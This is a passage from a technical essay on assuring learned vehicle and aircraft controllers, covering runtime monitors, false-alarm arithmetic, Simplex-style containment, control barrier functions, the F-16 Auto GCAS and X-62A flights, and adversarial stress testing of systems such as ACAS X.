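An alternative is to train a monitor on failures of the whole system. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, labelled an image as dangerous if TaxiNet would steer the plane off the runway from where the camera took it. They trained a second network on 240,000 labelled images from three airports, taken in the morning and at night, and tested it on late-afternoon images from those airports and two new ones. It flagged between 90 and 97 per cent of the dangerous images, depending on the airport and cloud conditions.

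The 2024 version flagged 98 per cent of dangerous images on average, and Chakraborty and colleagues tried to guarantee 99.5 per cent. They took images whose outcomes they knew and set the alarm threshold low enough to flag 99.5 per cent of the dangerous ones. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees the same rate only for new images of the same kind. Under a clear sky at Newark, which was not in the training data, the monitor flagged 98.1 per cent of dangerous images.

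At San Francisco, the other new airport, the monitor flagged 99.9 per cent of TaxiNet's failures, but its overall accuracy was only about 71 per cent. Since it missed almost no failures, nearly all its mistakes must have been false alarms, on almost three in every ten images. The monitor also did badly with yellow lines on one test runway. The lines caused TaxiNet to make errors, but no training runway had any, so the monitor could not have learned the connection.

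These monitors can in principle warn up to ten seconds ahead, because the 2024 labels extend that far into the future. Whether ten seconds is enough depends on the response, which the next section covers. Chakraborty and colleagues had the plane slow by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. At 25 images a second, all of them flagged, a plane moving at 5 metres per second would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. Slowing the plane still reduced the share of starting positions that led off the runway from about 26 to 15 per cent, since a slower plane has more time to turn.

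In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) present a monitor that directly forecasts the plane's distance from the centreline. It predicts a range of future distances from the network's recent estimates, the plane's actual recent distances and conditions such as cloud, and it warns if the pessimistic end of the range exceeds 5 metres. The monitor needs no access to the internals of the network it monitors, so it can be used even when a supplier keeps them secret. They compared four kinds of forecasting network, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate at predicting violations just far enough ahead to leave the minimum time to react.

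An earlier warning would have to rely on a less certain forecast, so it is hard for one monitor to provide both more time to respond and fewer false alarms.

### Monitors for landing in 2026

The most informative recent comparison of monitors used a related task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The first used position and attitude data to check that the aircraft was inside its operating domain, the second checked the images for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges, and the third checked for unusual values inside the network. The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images, by a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway.

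The first two columns below follow from the published results. The last is the error rate among the images that the monitor let through.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images wrongly rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar image | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Inside the network | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
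| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors but rejected 41 per cent of the images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors, so the images that all three monitors accepted were only slightly more reliable than the full set.

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the images. The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected everything under heavy blur or noise, but it rejected about 95 per cent of images in thick artificial fog, where the detector was still right 71 per cent of the time. Under a moderate frosted-glass effect, the detector's error rate rose to 39 per cent, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the families of monitor, so better ones may exist. They conclude that false rejections are still too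 common for safety-critical use.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more direct check, which is to identify the internal features that the network relies on to calculate the aircraft's position and discard the result if those features are absent. EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks in its guidance for monitoring of a network's internal representation of the situation as well as its input and output. The check could catch an image that looks ordinary and produces a confident answer without those features, but a network that finds all the right features and combines them wrongly would still pass.

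### One real alarm in 106

Suppose that danger is present in 1 of every 10,000 moments. A monitor detects 95 per cent of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million moments there are 100 dangerous ones, of which it detects 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe ones. The share of real alarms is

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094,

or about 1 in 106. At 25 images a second, this monitor would give a false alarm every four seconds.

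Better detection would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all 100 dangerous moments, only 1 alarm in 101 would be real. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to reduce false alarms from 1 in 100 safe moments to about 1 in 10,500. They can raise the alarm threshold, but then the monitor misses more dangerous moments. A threshold that reduced false alarms to 1 in 10,000 safe moments and detection to 60 per cent would make 3 alarms in 8 real, but the monitor would miss 40 of the 100 dangerous moments.

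The right threshold therefore depends on what the alarm triggers. If one alarm in 106 is real, a response is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is more than 105 times the harm a needless response causes. Slowing slightly could easily meet that condition, but hard braking in traffic might not. Roughly this problem led Uber to delay braking. A designer can use a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping.

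Requiring several alarms in a row is another common remedy. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a version of TaxiNet in which the plane aborts after a set number of consecutive failed checks. Successive images are nearly identical, however, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent and each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next image, the rate of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 per cent, which is little better than the rate for a single alarm. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million tries.

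Tests often hide this problem because danger is common in them. About a quarter of TaxiNet's starting positions at one airport were dangerous. At that rate, 97 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. In the 2018 study of neuron patterns, the monitor warned on 4.58 per cent of traffic-sign images, and the network was wrong on about 55 per cent of those images. If the network had been wrong on only 1 image in 10,000 and the monitor had raised false alarms at the same rate, at best about 1 warning in 200 would have been real.

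### Incident alarms for a fleet

A company can also monitor its whole fleet by counting incidents. Safety engineers set limits on these counts and call each count with its limit a safety performance indicator. Each indicator tests one of the company's safety claims, such as "our cars move off while a school bus's stop arm is out less than once in 10,000 encounters". If the count exceeds the limit, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

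Suppose a fleet averages two incidents of some kind a week, and a new release doubles the average to four. Weekly counts vary by chance, so the company raises an alarm only when it records six or more incidents in a week. If incidents occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives a 21.5 per cent chance of an alarm each week at the new rate. The expected wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.215, or nearly five weeks, during which the fleet has about 19 incidents.

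| Alarm at this many incidents in a week | Average wait after the rate doubles | Average time between false alarms at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 2.7 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 6 | 4.7 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 7 | 9.0 weeks | more than 4 years |

If a company releases software every six weeks and sets its alarm at seven, it has about an even chance of replacing the faulty release before the alarm sounds. An alarm at four or five makes more sense if it only prompts an engineer to look at the recordings. A limit that automatically takes cars off the road probably needs to be higher, unless a single incident is serious enough to justify a limit of one. Companies can also add up the excess over several weeks, which usually reveals a lasting increase sooner for the same number of false alarms.

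Larger counts make detection faster. If the average rises from 20 to 40 a week and the alarm is set at 31, the expected wait is just over a week, with false alarms slightly rarer than in the six-incident example. A fleet ten times as large would produce such counts, but it would also have about 43 incidents before the alarm. It would be better to count milder events. For example, an airport could count the times a taxiing plane strays 3 metres from the centreline, which happens more often than a plane leaving the runway. This works only if the mild events become more common for the same reasons as the serious ones.

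Counting milder events reduces the harm done before an alarm, but something still has to go wrong first. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault through a rise in incidents in which cars had already passed buses. Monitors inside the vehicle can warn before harm occurs, but they also depend on past data, because engineers train them and set their thresholds on earlier images.

### Separate counts for separate conditions

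*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate record of a component's successes and failures in each, because an average can hide a weakness in one situation. A company could collect these records in shadow mode, in which the component processes real data without controlling the vehicle. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits each result between the possible situations according to their probability. If there is an 80 per cent chance of fog and a 20 per cent chance of clear weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather.

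Herd and colleagues tried this on an object detector and a public set of road images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65 per cent. In clear daylight it also found 65 per cent, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22. CUBICS adds a small allowance for ignorance to such figures, and estimates 25 per cent for the fog case, with high uncertainty. When the detector missed the only truck in the foggy night images, CUBICS estimated 33 per cent, where a simple success rate would have been zero.

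They treat the foggy dawn result as a reason to test more or to keep the system out of such conditions. The second option seems safer. If the 22 people were independent trials, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 8 to 45 per cent, well below the overall figure. Some of them may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken the evidence, but it would make little sense to drive in fog while waiting for more.

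The method counts a missed pedestrian far away the same as one directly ahead. It also never discounts old evidence, so after a new release the records would still include the previous software's performance. Restarting the records with each release would solve that, but would leave even fewer observations of rare conditions. Dividing situations more finely would also leave fewer observations of each. Ten conditions with three levels each make 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test images.

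The usefulness of the records depends on which conditions the engineers choose to record. If they had sorted TaxiNet's failures by cloud cover and time of day, clear afternoons would have stood out even if nobody had thought of shadows. The failures at the runway intersection would have been spread across all weather and all hours, so they would have stood out only if someone had also recorded the plane's position along the runway.

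## Containing a learned controller: from the F-16 to the X-62A

An alarm improves safety only if something acts on it. In the TaxiNet experiments, the plane responded by slowing down. Runtime assurance goes further and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the method and its limits, using a system on the F-16 fighter as its main example.

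The classic design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. An untrusted primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, does the normal work. A backup controller can do little except keep the vehicle safe. A monitor watches for danger, and a switch decides which controller's commands reach the brakes or the wings. In a common version, the following happens many times a second:

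1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle would reach by carrying it out.
3. Starting from that predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup. It checks that the vehicle would stay within its limits until it reached a state it can hold indefinitely, such as standing still.
4. If the check succeeds, the switch lets the command through. If it fails, the backup takes over. The vehicle passed the same check one step earlier, so the backup can still save it.

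Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but they can leave the primary controller unverified. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat this verification when the primary controller changes. This is very attractive for a company that retrains its software continuously, because evidence about the containment would remain valid after each release, unlike evidence from road miles.

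### States from which the backup can recover

Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid the crash. A monitor that intervened only when the rule was broken, or nearly broken, would act too late. It has to keep the vehicle in recoverable states, meaning those from which the backup controller can obey the rule indefinitely.

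For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking b, the recoverable states are those where

d ≥ v² / 2b.

At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the backup took over 20 metres from the wall, the car would still hit it at about 9 m/s, even with perfect braking.

The switch must happen slightly before the edge, because the monitor checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. At 26 metres the backup can still save the car, but by the next check the car would be at 24 metres and it would be too late, so the backup has to take over at 26. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car needs another 10 metres.

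The recoverable states also depend on the backup and the conditions. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor set for a dry road would switch about 25 metres too late. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup must end in a different state, such as circling at constant height.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, but this becomes impractical for complicated vehicles. They can instead simulate the backup during operation, as in the steps above, although small errors in the model grow the further ahead they simulate. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends this second approach to unverified backups, even neural networks. The monitor checks each escape plan the backup proposes and stores the last one that passed. If the backup later proposes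 a bad plan, the vehicle follows the stored one. In the paper's simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding despite occasionally producing unsafe commands. The safety proof depends on the monitor's model of the aircraft, so engineers still have to show that the model matches the real one.

### Filters, shields and barrier functions

Switching to a backup controller is abrupt, and a car whose backup can only brake fully will be unpleasant to ride in. If the primary controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may drive back towards the same hazard, and the two controllers can then alternate rapidly. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until some further condition holds. They can also use a filter, which changes the primary controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe.

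Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the recoverable states and zero at their edge. For the car, h is the distance to spare after braking:

h = d − v² / 2b.

The filter allows h to shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left, so h never falls below zero. With u for acceleration and γ for the permitted rate, the condition is

−v(1 + u/b) ≥ −γh, so u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

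Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the primary controller's request. The next table compares the filter with a switch for a car moving at 20 metres per second, with γ set to 1 per second and the interval between checks ignored.

| Distance to the wall | What the switch allows | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | any command | acceleration up to 8 m/s² |
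| 45 m | any command | steady speed or braking |
| 35 m | any command | braking at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | full braking only | full braking only |

The filter is gentler but intervenes earlier. At 45 metres it already prevents acceleration, although the car has 20 metres to spare. A larger γ would let the car get closer at full speed, but the filter would then intervene more sharply.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, call a similar mechanism a shield. If an agent can turn left, turn right or go straight, and turning left leads to an unrecoverable state, the shield blocks the left turn, both during training and afterwards if needed. Penalizing crashes makes them rarer but doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will avoid them. An agent that has always trained with a shield might come to depend on it, and Hobbs and colleagues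 consider how best to use shields in training an open question.

### The F-16's last-second pull-up

The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else.

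The backup is a single manoeuvre: the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map, plus a safety margin. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre, and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Engineers can test one fixed manoeuvre far more thoroughly than a system that calculates the best escape for each situation, and pilots already knew this one from their training.

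The designers of the collision-avoidance system Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Not interfering ranked above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers they would probably do so after a single needless pull-up. The designers therefore needed to know when an intervention feels needless to pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic pull-up was acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

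Because of this ranking, Auto GCAS is designed not to intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying very slowly, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At 900 feet per second, the 1.5-second limit equals 1,350 feet of descent, so the designers had accepted very late interventions to keep needless ones rare.

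Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents. A count of saves cannot confirm that figure, because it leaves out any accidents the system failed to prevent, but the saves are strong evidence that a narrow backup can work in service. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. AETC's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows technicians servicing F-16 units in March 2026.

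### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and to accept commands from experimental software. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The ACE programme made 21 flights by September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024) and ended with practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

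Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The team could work in a way that an airline could not because it did not rely on the agents being safe. Two pilots sat in the cockpit, switched between agents to compare them and could disengage the software at any time. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first and attacked only later.

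*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for similar flights, lists further precautions. Engineers would simulate every scenario before flying it, keep enough space between aircraft for a pilot to recover, and have the safety pilot take over if other traffic came close.

These safety pilots had much the same job as Uber's operator in Tempe, but in far better conditions. They were two test pilots on short, planned flights in controlled airspace. They still had little time to react during the dogfights, when the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. The spacing and the gradual build-up therefore mattered at least as much as the pilots' ability to intervene.

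The pilots never had to disengage the software during the dogfights, and Defense News (2024) reports more broadly that they never had to take over. If that is true of all 21 flights, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of needing a takeover is still about 13 per cent per flight. The software kept changing, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system. The flights also did not test whether the pilots could have rescued the aircraft from a real failure.

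An automatic filter got a harder test on the same aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. Their filter blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the recoverable states, and β sets how sharply the filter reacts. Far from the edge, λ, the backup's share of control, is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge λ is one, and the backup has full control and makes a level turn away from the boundary. If h were measured in seconds and β were 0.5, the backup's share would be under 1 per cent at ten seconds and 37 per cent at two.

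The filter completed all 14 tests. In one, the pilot repeatedly pushed towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. But the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the filter's model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the height limits. The mathematical guarantee applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point in still air, so these small overshoots help show how far the real aircraft departs from that model.

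No learned agent flew in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had put a related filter around a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

Learned agents have since taken on harder tasks. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that in 2026 they used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights. Bennet (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* that the school ran two test programmes in parallel, with the aircraft following the software's commands within limits that users set. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reports more than 30 proposals for X-62A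 tests in 2027 and 2028, although the organisers had planned to choose only three. Pilots still fly aboard for safety.

### ASTM F3269 and certification

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this kind of containment. The 2017 edition applies to uncrewed aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way. It is based on Simplex and allows several backups, for example one each for terrain, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. The 2021 edition applies to aircraft more generally and allows for filters as well as switches.

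Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a near-term route to certification, since an authority could examine the simple parts by familiar methods. That route was not open when the X-62A flew its dogfights. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. F3269 gives engineers an architecture, but they still have to convince an authority that their monitor detects the danger and that their backup can handle it. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still writing a process standard for learned components in aviation, according to *GURU* (2026).

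### When one cause defeats both controller and monitor

Suppose that a learned controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, or at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and that its monitor misses 1 per cent of failures. Suppose also that the backup always works. If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with the cause of the controller's failure, the rate of uncontained failures is

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

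Now suppose that 5 per cent of the controller's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both of them use. The monitor misses all of these and 1 per cent of the rest:

10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The rate is six times as high, although the controller is no worse and the monitor is just as good at detecting every other failure. Improving the monitor barely helps:

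| Share of controller failures that also blind the monitor | Uncontained failures per million hours if the monitor misses 1% of the rest | If it misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

At 5 per cent, making the monitor ten times better reduces the rate by only about a seventh. Removing the shared cause, for instance by giving the monitor its own sensor, would help more.

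It is also hard to show that only a small proportion of controller failures blind the monitor. By the rule of three, engineers would need to observe about 300 controller failures, none of which blinded the monitor, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the proportion is below 1 per cent. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that would take three million hours. Engineers can create failures in simulation, but only from causes they have thought of.

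*GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where the main common-cause concern is software faults that affect every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. Different designs help against programming errors, but less against weather that disturbs both sensors.

Auto GCAS does well on this count because a pilot who faints or becomes disoriented does not impair the monitor. AFRL explains that the system finds its position by satellite navigation and looks up the terrain in a database.

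### Why city streets are harder

A fighter at 20,000 feet has empty air around it and usually several seconds to recover, but a car in traffic has neither. If two cars approach each other on a two-lane road at 25 metres per second each, and the other driver swerves across when they are 20 metres apart, they collide in 0.4 seconds and no backup can prevent it. If the monitor treated every such swerve as possible, no state on the road would count as recoverable, and the car could never set off. Designers must therefore assume that other drivers mostly keep to their lanes, and their guarantee holds only while that assumption is true.

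Cars also have no manoeuvre that, like an aircraft's pull-up, is nearly always right. Stopping or pulling over can do harm, as Cruise's crash and the San Francisco blackout showed. For a car already waiting behind a school bus, though, staying where it is is an excellent backup. A simple rule that blocked any movement while the stop arm was out could have contained Waymo's fault, whichever part of the software commanded the movement, provided the car recognised the stop arm.

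That proviso is often the weakest part of the method. The monitor in the wall example needs the distance to the wall. On a street, the distances to people and vehicles usually come from the same learned perception that the primary controller uses. If a distance may be wrong by 2 metres, engineers can add 2 metres to the margin. A wider margin doesn't help when the software has not detected a pedestrian, because the monitor has no distance to check.

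Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want perception components to report "unknown" when they are uncertain, so that later components don't treat a guess as a fact. The backup could then slow the car. This is sensible, but it doesn't help when a component is confident and wrong. A separate radar with simple braking logic depends less on the perception components. The test car in Tempe had something close to that, Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off.

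Several backups can give conflicting commands, as Uber's and Volvo's braking systems could. An aircraft near the ground might need to avoid another aircraft, and a backup designed only to avoid the other aircraft could dive into a hillside. Hobbs and colleagues describe two remedies. Engineers can build one backup that handles both dangers, which gives better manoeuvres but takes longer and costs much more. Or they can keep the backups separate and deal with the most urgent danger first, but the aircraft may then enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground.

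The difficulty grows when several components each have their own backup. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles this with contracts that state what each component assumes and guarantees. Without them, a car's steering backup might depend on hard braking while the braking backup was limiting the brakes to prevent a skid. Each backup would pass its own tests, but together they would create a new interaction failure inside the car's safety system.

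Each added part can also break or give an attacker something to exploit. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could do the whole job.

Updates can undermine a backup too. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a simulated robot arm through six rounds of software upgrades. When they installed each new version directly, 60 per cent of activations were unsafe by the last round. None were unsafe when they first checked each version's effects on permissions, behaviour and recovery, but the arm completed 67.4 per cent of its tasks instead of 72.9 per cent. When a new version went wrong after activation, returning to the old one worked only 79.8 per cent of the time.

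This limits the promise that engineers can change the primary controller without verifying the containment again. The promise holds if the update changes only the commands the controller proposes. But if a release also retrains the perception system the monitor relies on, as may happen in a driverless car, engineers have changed the monitor too and must test it again.

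## Searching for failures on purpose: stress tests and independent red teams

When a release changes the software that a monitor relies on, engineers can rerun existing tests, such as a covering array or a set of recorded encounters. These tests are fixed in advance, whereas a search uses each result to choose the next test. For example, if a simulated car passes within 2 metres of a pedestrian who steps out after 3 seconds, the search tries 2.8 and 3.2 seconds, then continues in whichever direction brings the car closer to the pedestrian.

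The program acts as an adversary. It chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other drivers, and receives a reward when the system fails. A program rewarded only for failures would mostly find useless ones, because an oncoming car can nearly always swerve across the road too late for any automated driving system to avoid it. A good reward therefore also favours likely disturbances.

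### Stress-testing ACAS X

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) built a search of this kind in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS.

Each simulation began with two aircraft, both fitted with ACAS X. A statistical model built from American radar data supplied their starting positions and the probability of every turn, climb and change of speed. The search program chose among these manoeuvres to find near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When ACAS X gave an instruction, the simulated pilot obeyed after five seconds, or three if the instruction changed an earlier one.

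The testers had ACAS X only as a compiled program and couldn't see its internal state, so they controlled the random seeds, the numbers from which a simulator generates its random choices. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same flight, which let the search program return to a promising moment and try another continuation. The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which runs most of its simulations on the branches with the highest rewards but keeps sampling less-explored ones.

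At each step, the program received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvre it had chosen. At the end, it received a fixed bonus if there was a near-collision, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among flights that end in a near-collision, the most probable one has the highest total reward. In the made-up example below, flights last three steps, the bonus is zero and distances are in feet.

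| Simulated flight | Probability of each step | Sum of logarithms | Closest approach | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flying | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.3 | 800 feet | −800.3 |
| One mild turn inwards | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | −2.5 | 600 feet | −602.5 |
| One bizarre dive | 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | −9.4 | near-collision | −9.4 |
| Three slightly unusual manoeuvres | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −6.9 | near-collision | −6.9 |

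The mild turn scores higher than ordinary flying even though it doesn't cause a near-collision, so the program has a direction to search in. The bizarre dive causes a near-collision but ranks below the three more plausible manoeuvres.

Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near-collision in 18 of the 100 situations. With three aircraft, they found one in 25 of 100. Random sampling, given the same computing time on the same laptop, found none in the two-aircraft case. These counts measure how often the search succeeded, not the failure rate of ACAS X, because an adversary was steering the aircraft from starting positions that were already likely to lead to trouble.

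Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. The systems agree in pairs which aircraft will climb and which will descend, and the search exposed a flaw in this coordination when three aircraft were involved. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from its two neighbours normally stays level while they pass above and below. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none of them moved out of the way. The rule works for any two aircraft and fails only for three, which makes the failure an emergent behaviour. The developers already knew of the flaw and were working on it.

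The simulator left out the early warnings that make real pilots aware of nearby traffic, which probably exaggerated the danger from sudden manoeuvres. But it also gave ACAS X noise-free sensors, which may have hidden other failures.

In a second set of experiments, the search program ran two simulators with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, and earned rewards when only one system failed. Across 2,700 starting situations, it found 10 that led to near-collisions only with ACAS X in use and 22 that did so only with TCAS. In separate large simulations, ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17 to 54 per cent. ACAS X still did worse than TCAS in a few situations, partly because it gives its instructions later to avoid needless ones.

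A car company could compare two releases in the same way, using the old release as the baseline instead of TCAS. Replaying recorded encounters shows whether the new release handles those scenes, but a comparative search could also find an unrecorded scene where only the new release drives past a stopped school bus.

### Conflicts between driving features

Testers can also search for conflicts between a system's own features. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues tested two versions of a partly self-driving system from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. Each version had four features: cruise control that follows the car ahead, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. An integration component decided which feature's commands reached the brakes, throttle and steering.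 IEE's engineers had written different priority rules for each version to resolve the conflicts they knew about.

The researchers counted a failure only when the complete system broke a safety requirement that the responsible feature, running alone in the same situation, would have met. For example, if pedestrian protection alone stops the car in time but the car with all four features hits the pedestrian, the features have interacted badly.

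Their program started with varied traffic situations and kept the ones that came closest to a failure. It then combined and altered their speeds, positions and angles to produce new situations. It measured closeness in three ways: how near a test came to executing a particular branch of the integration component, to breaking a requirement, and to making one feature override another unsafely. The researchers also tried the search with only some of these measures, running each variant for 12 hours and repeating it 20 times.

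| What the search aimed for | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Executing every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Executing every branch and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these, plus unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every variant executed all the branches of the integration component, so a company that relied on branch coverage could have reported 100 per cent and still missed most of the failures. IEE's engineers examined four randomly chosen failures. They said they had not known about them, agreed that interactions had caused them, and saw how to change the priority rules. The search ran on models that engineers build before they write the final software, when such changes are still easy to make.

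Each simulation contained one car ahead, one pedestrian, one traffic sign and a level of fog. The search could find surprising combinations of these, but it could not find conflicts involving a siren or a keep-clear zone. Like a covering array, a search is limited to the factors people include.

### Adversarial traffic

Neither of these searches estimates how often a failure would happen in ordinary use. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a way to make simulated traffic more dangerous and still estimate the ordinary crash rate. Most vehicles in the simulator drive as recorded human drivers do, and a neural network controls when one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

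The method corrects for the extra danger with importance sampling. Let x be a test drive, P(x) its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the adversarial traffic. Then

crash rate = average of [crash × P(x)/q(x)],

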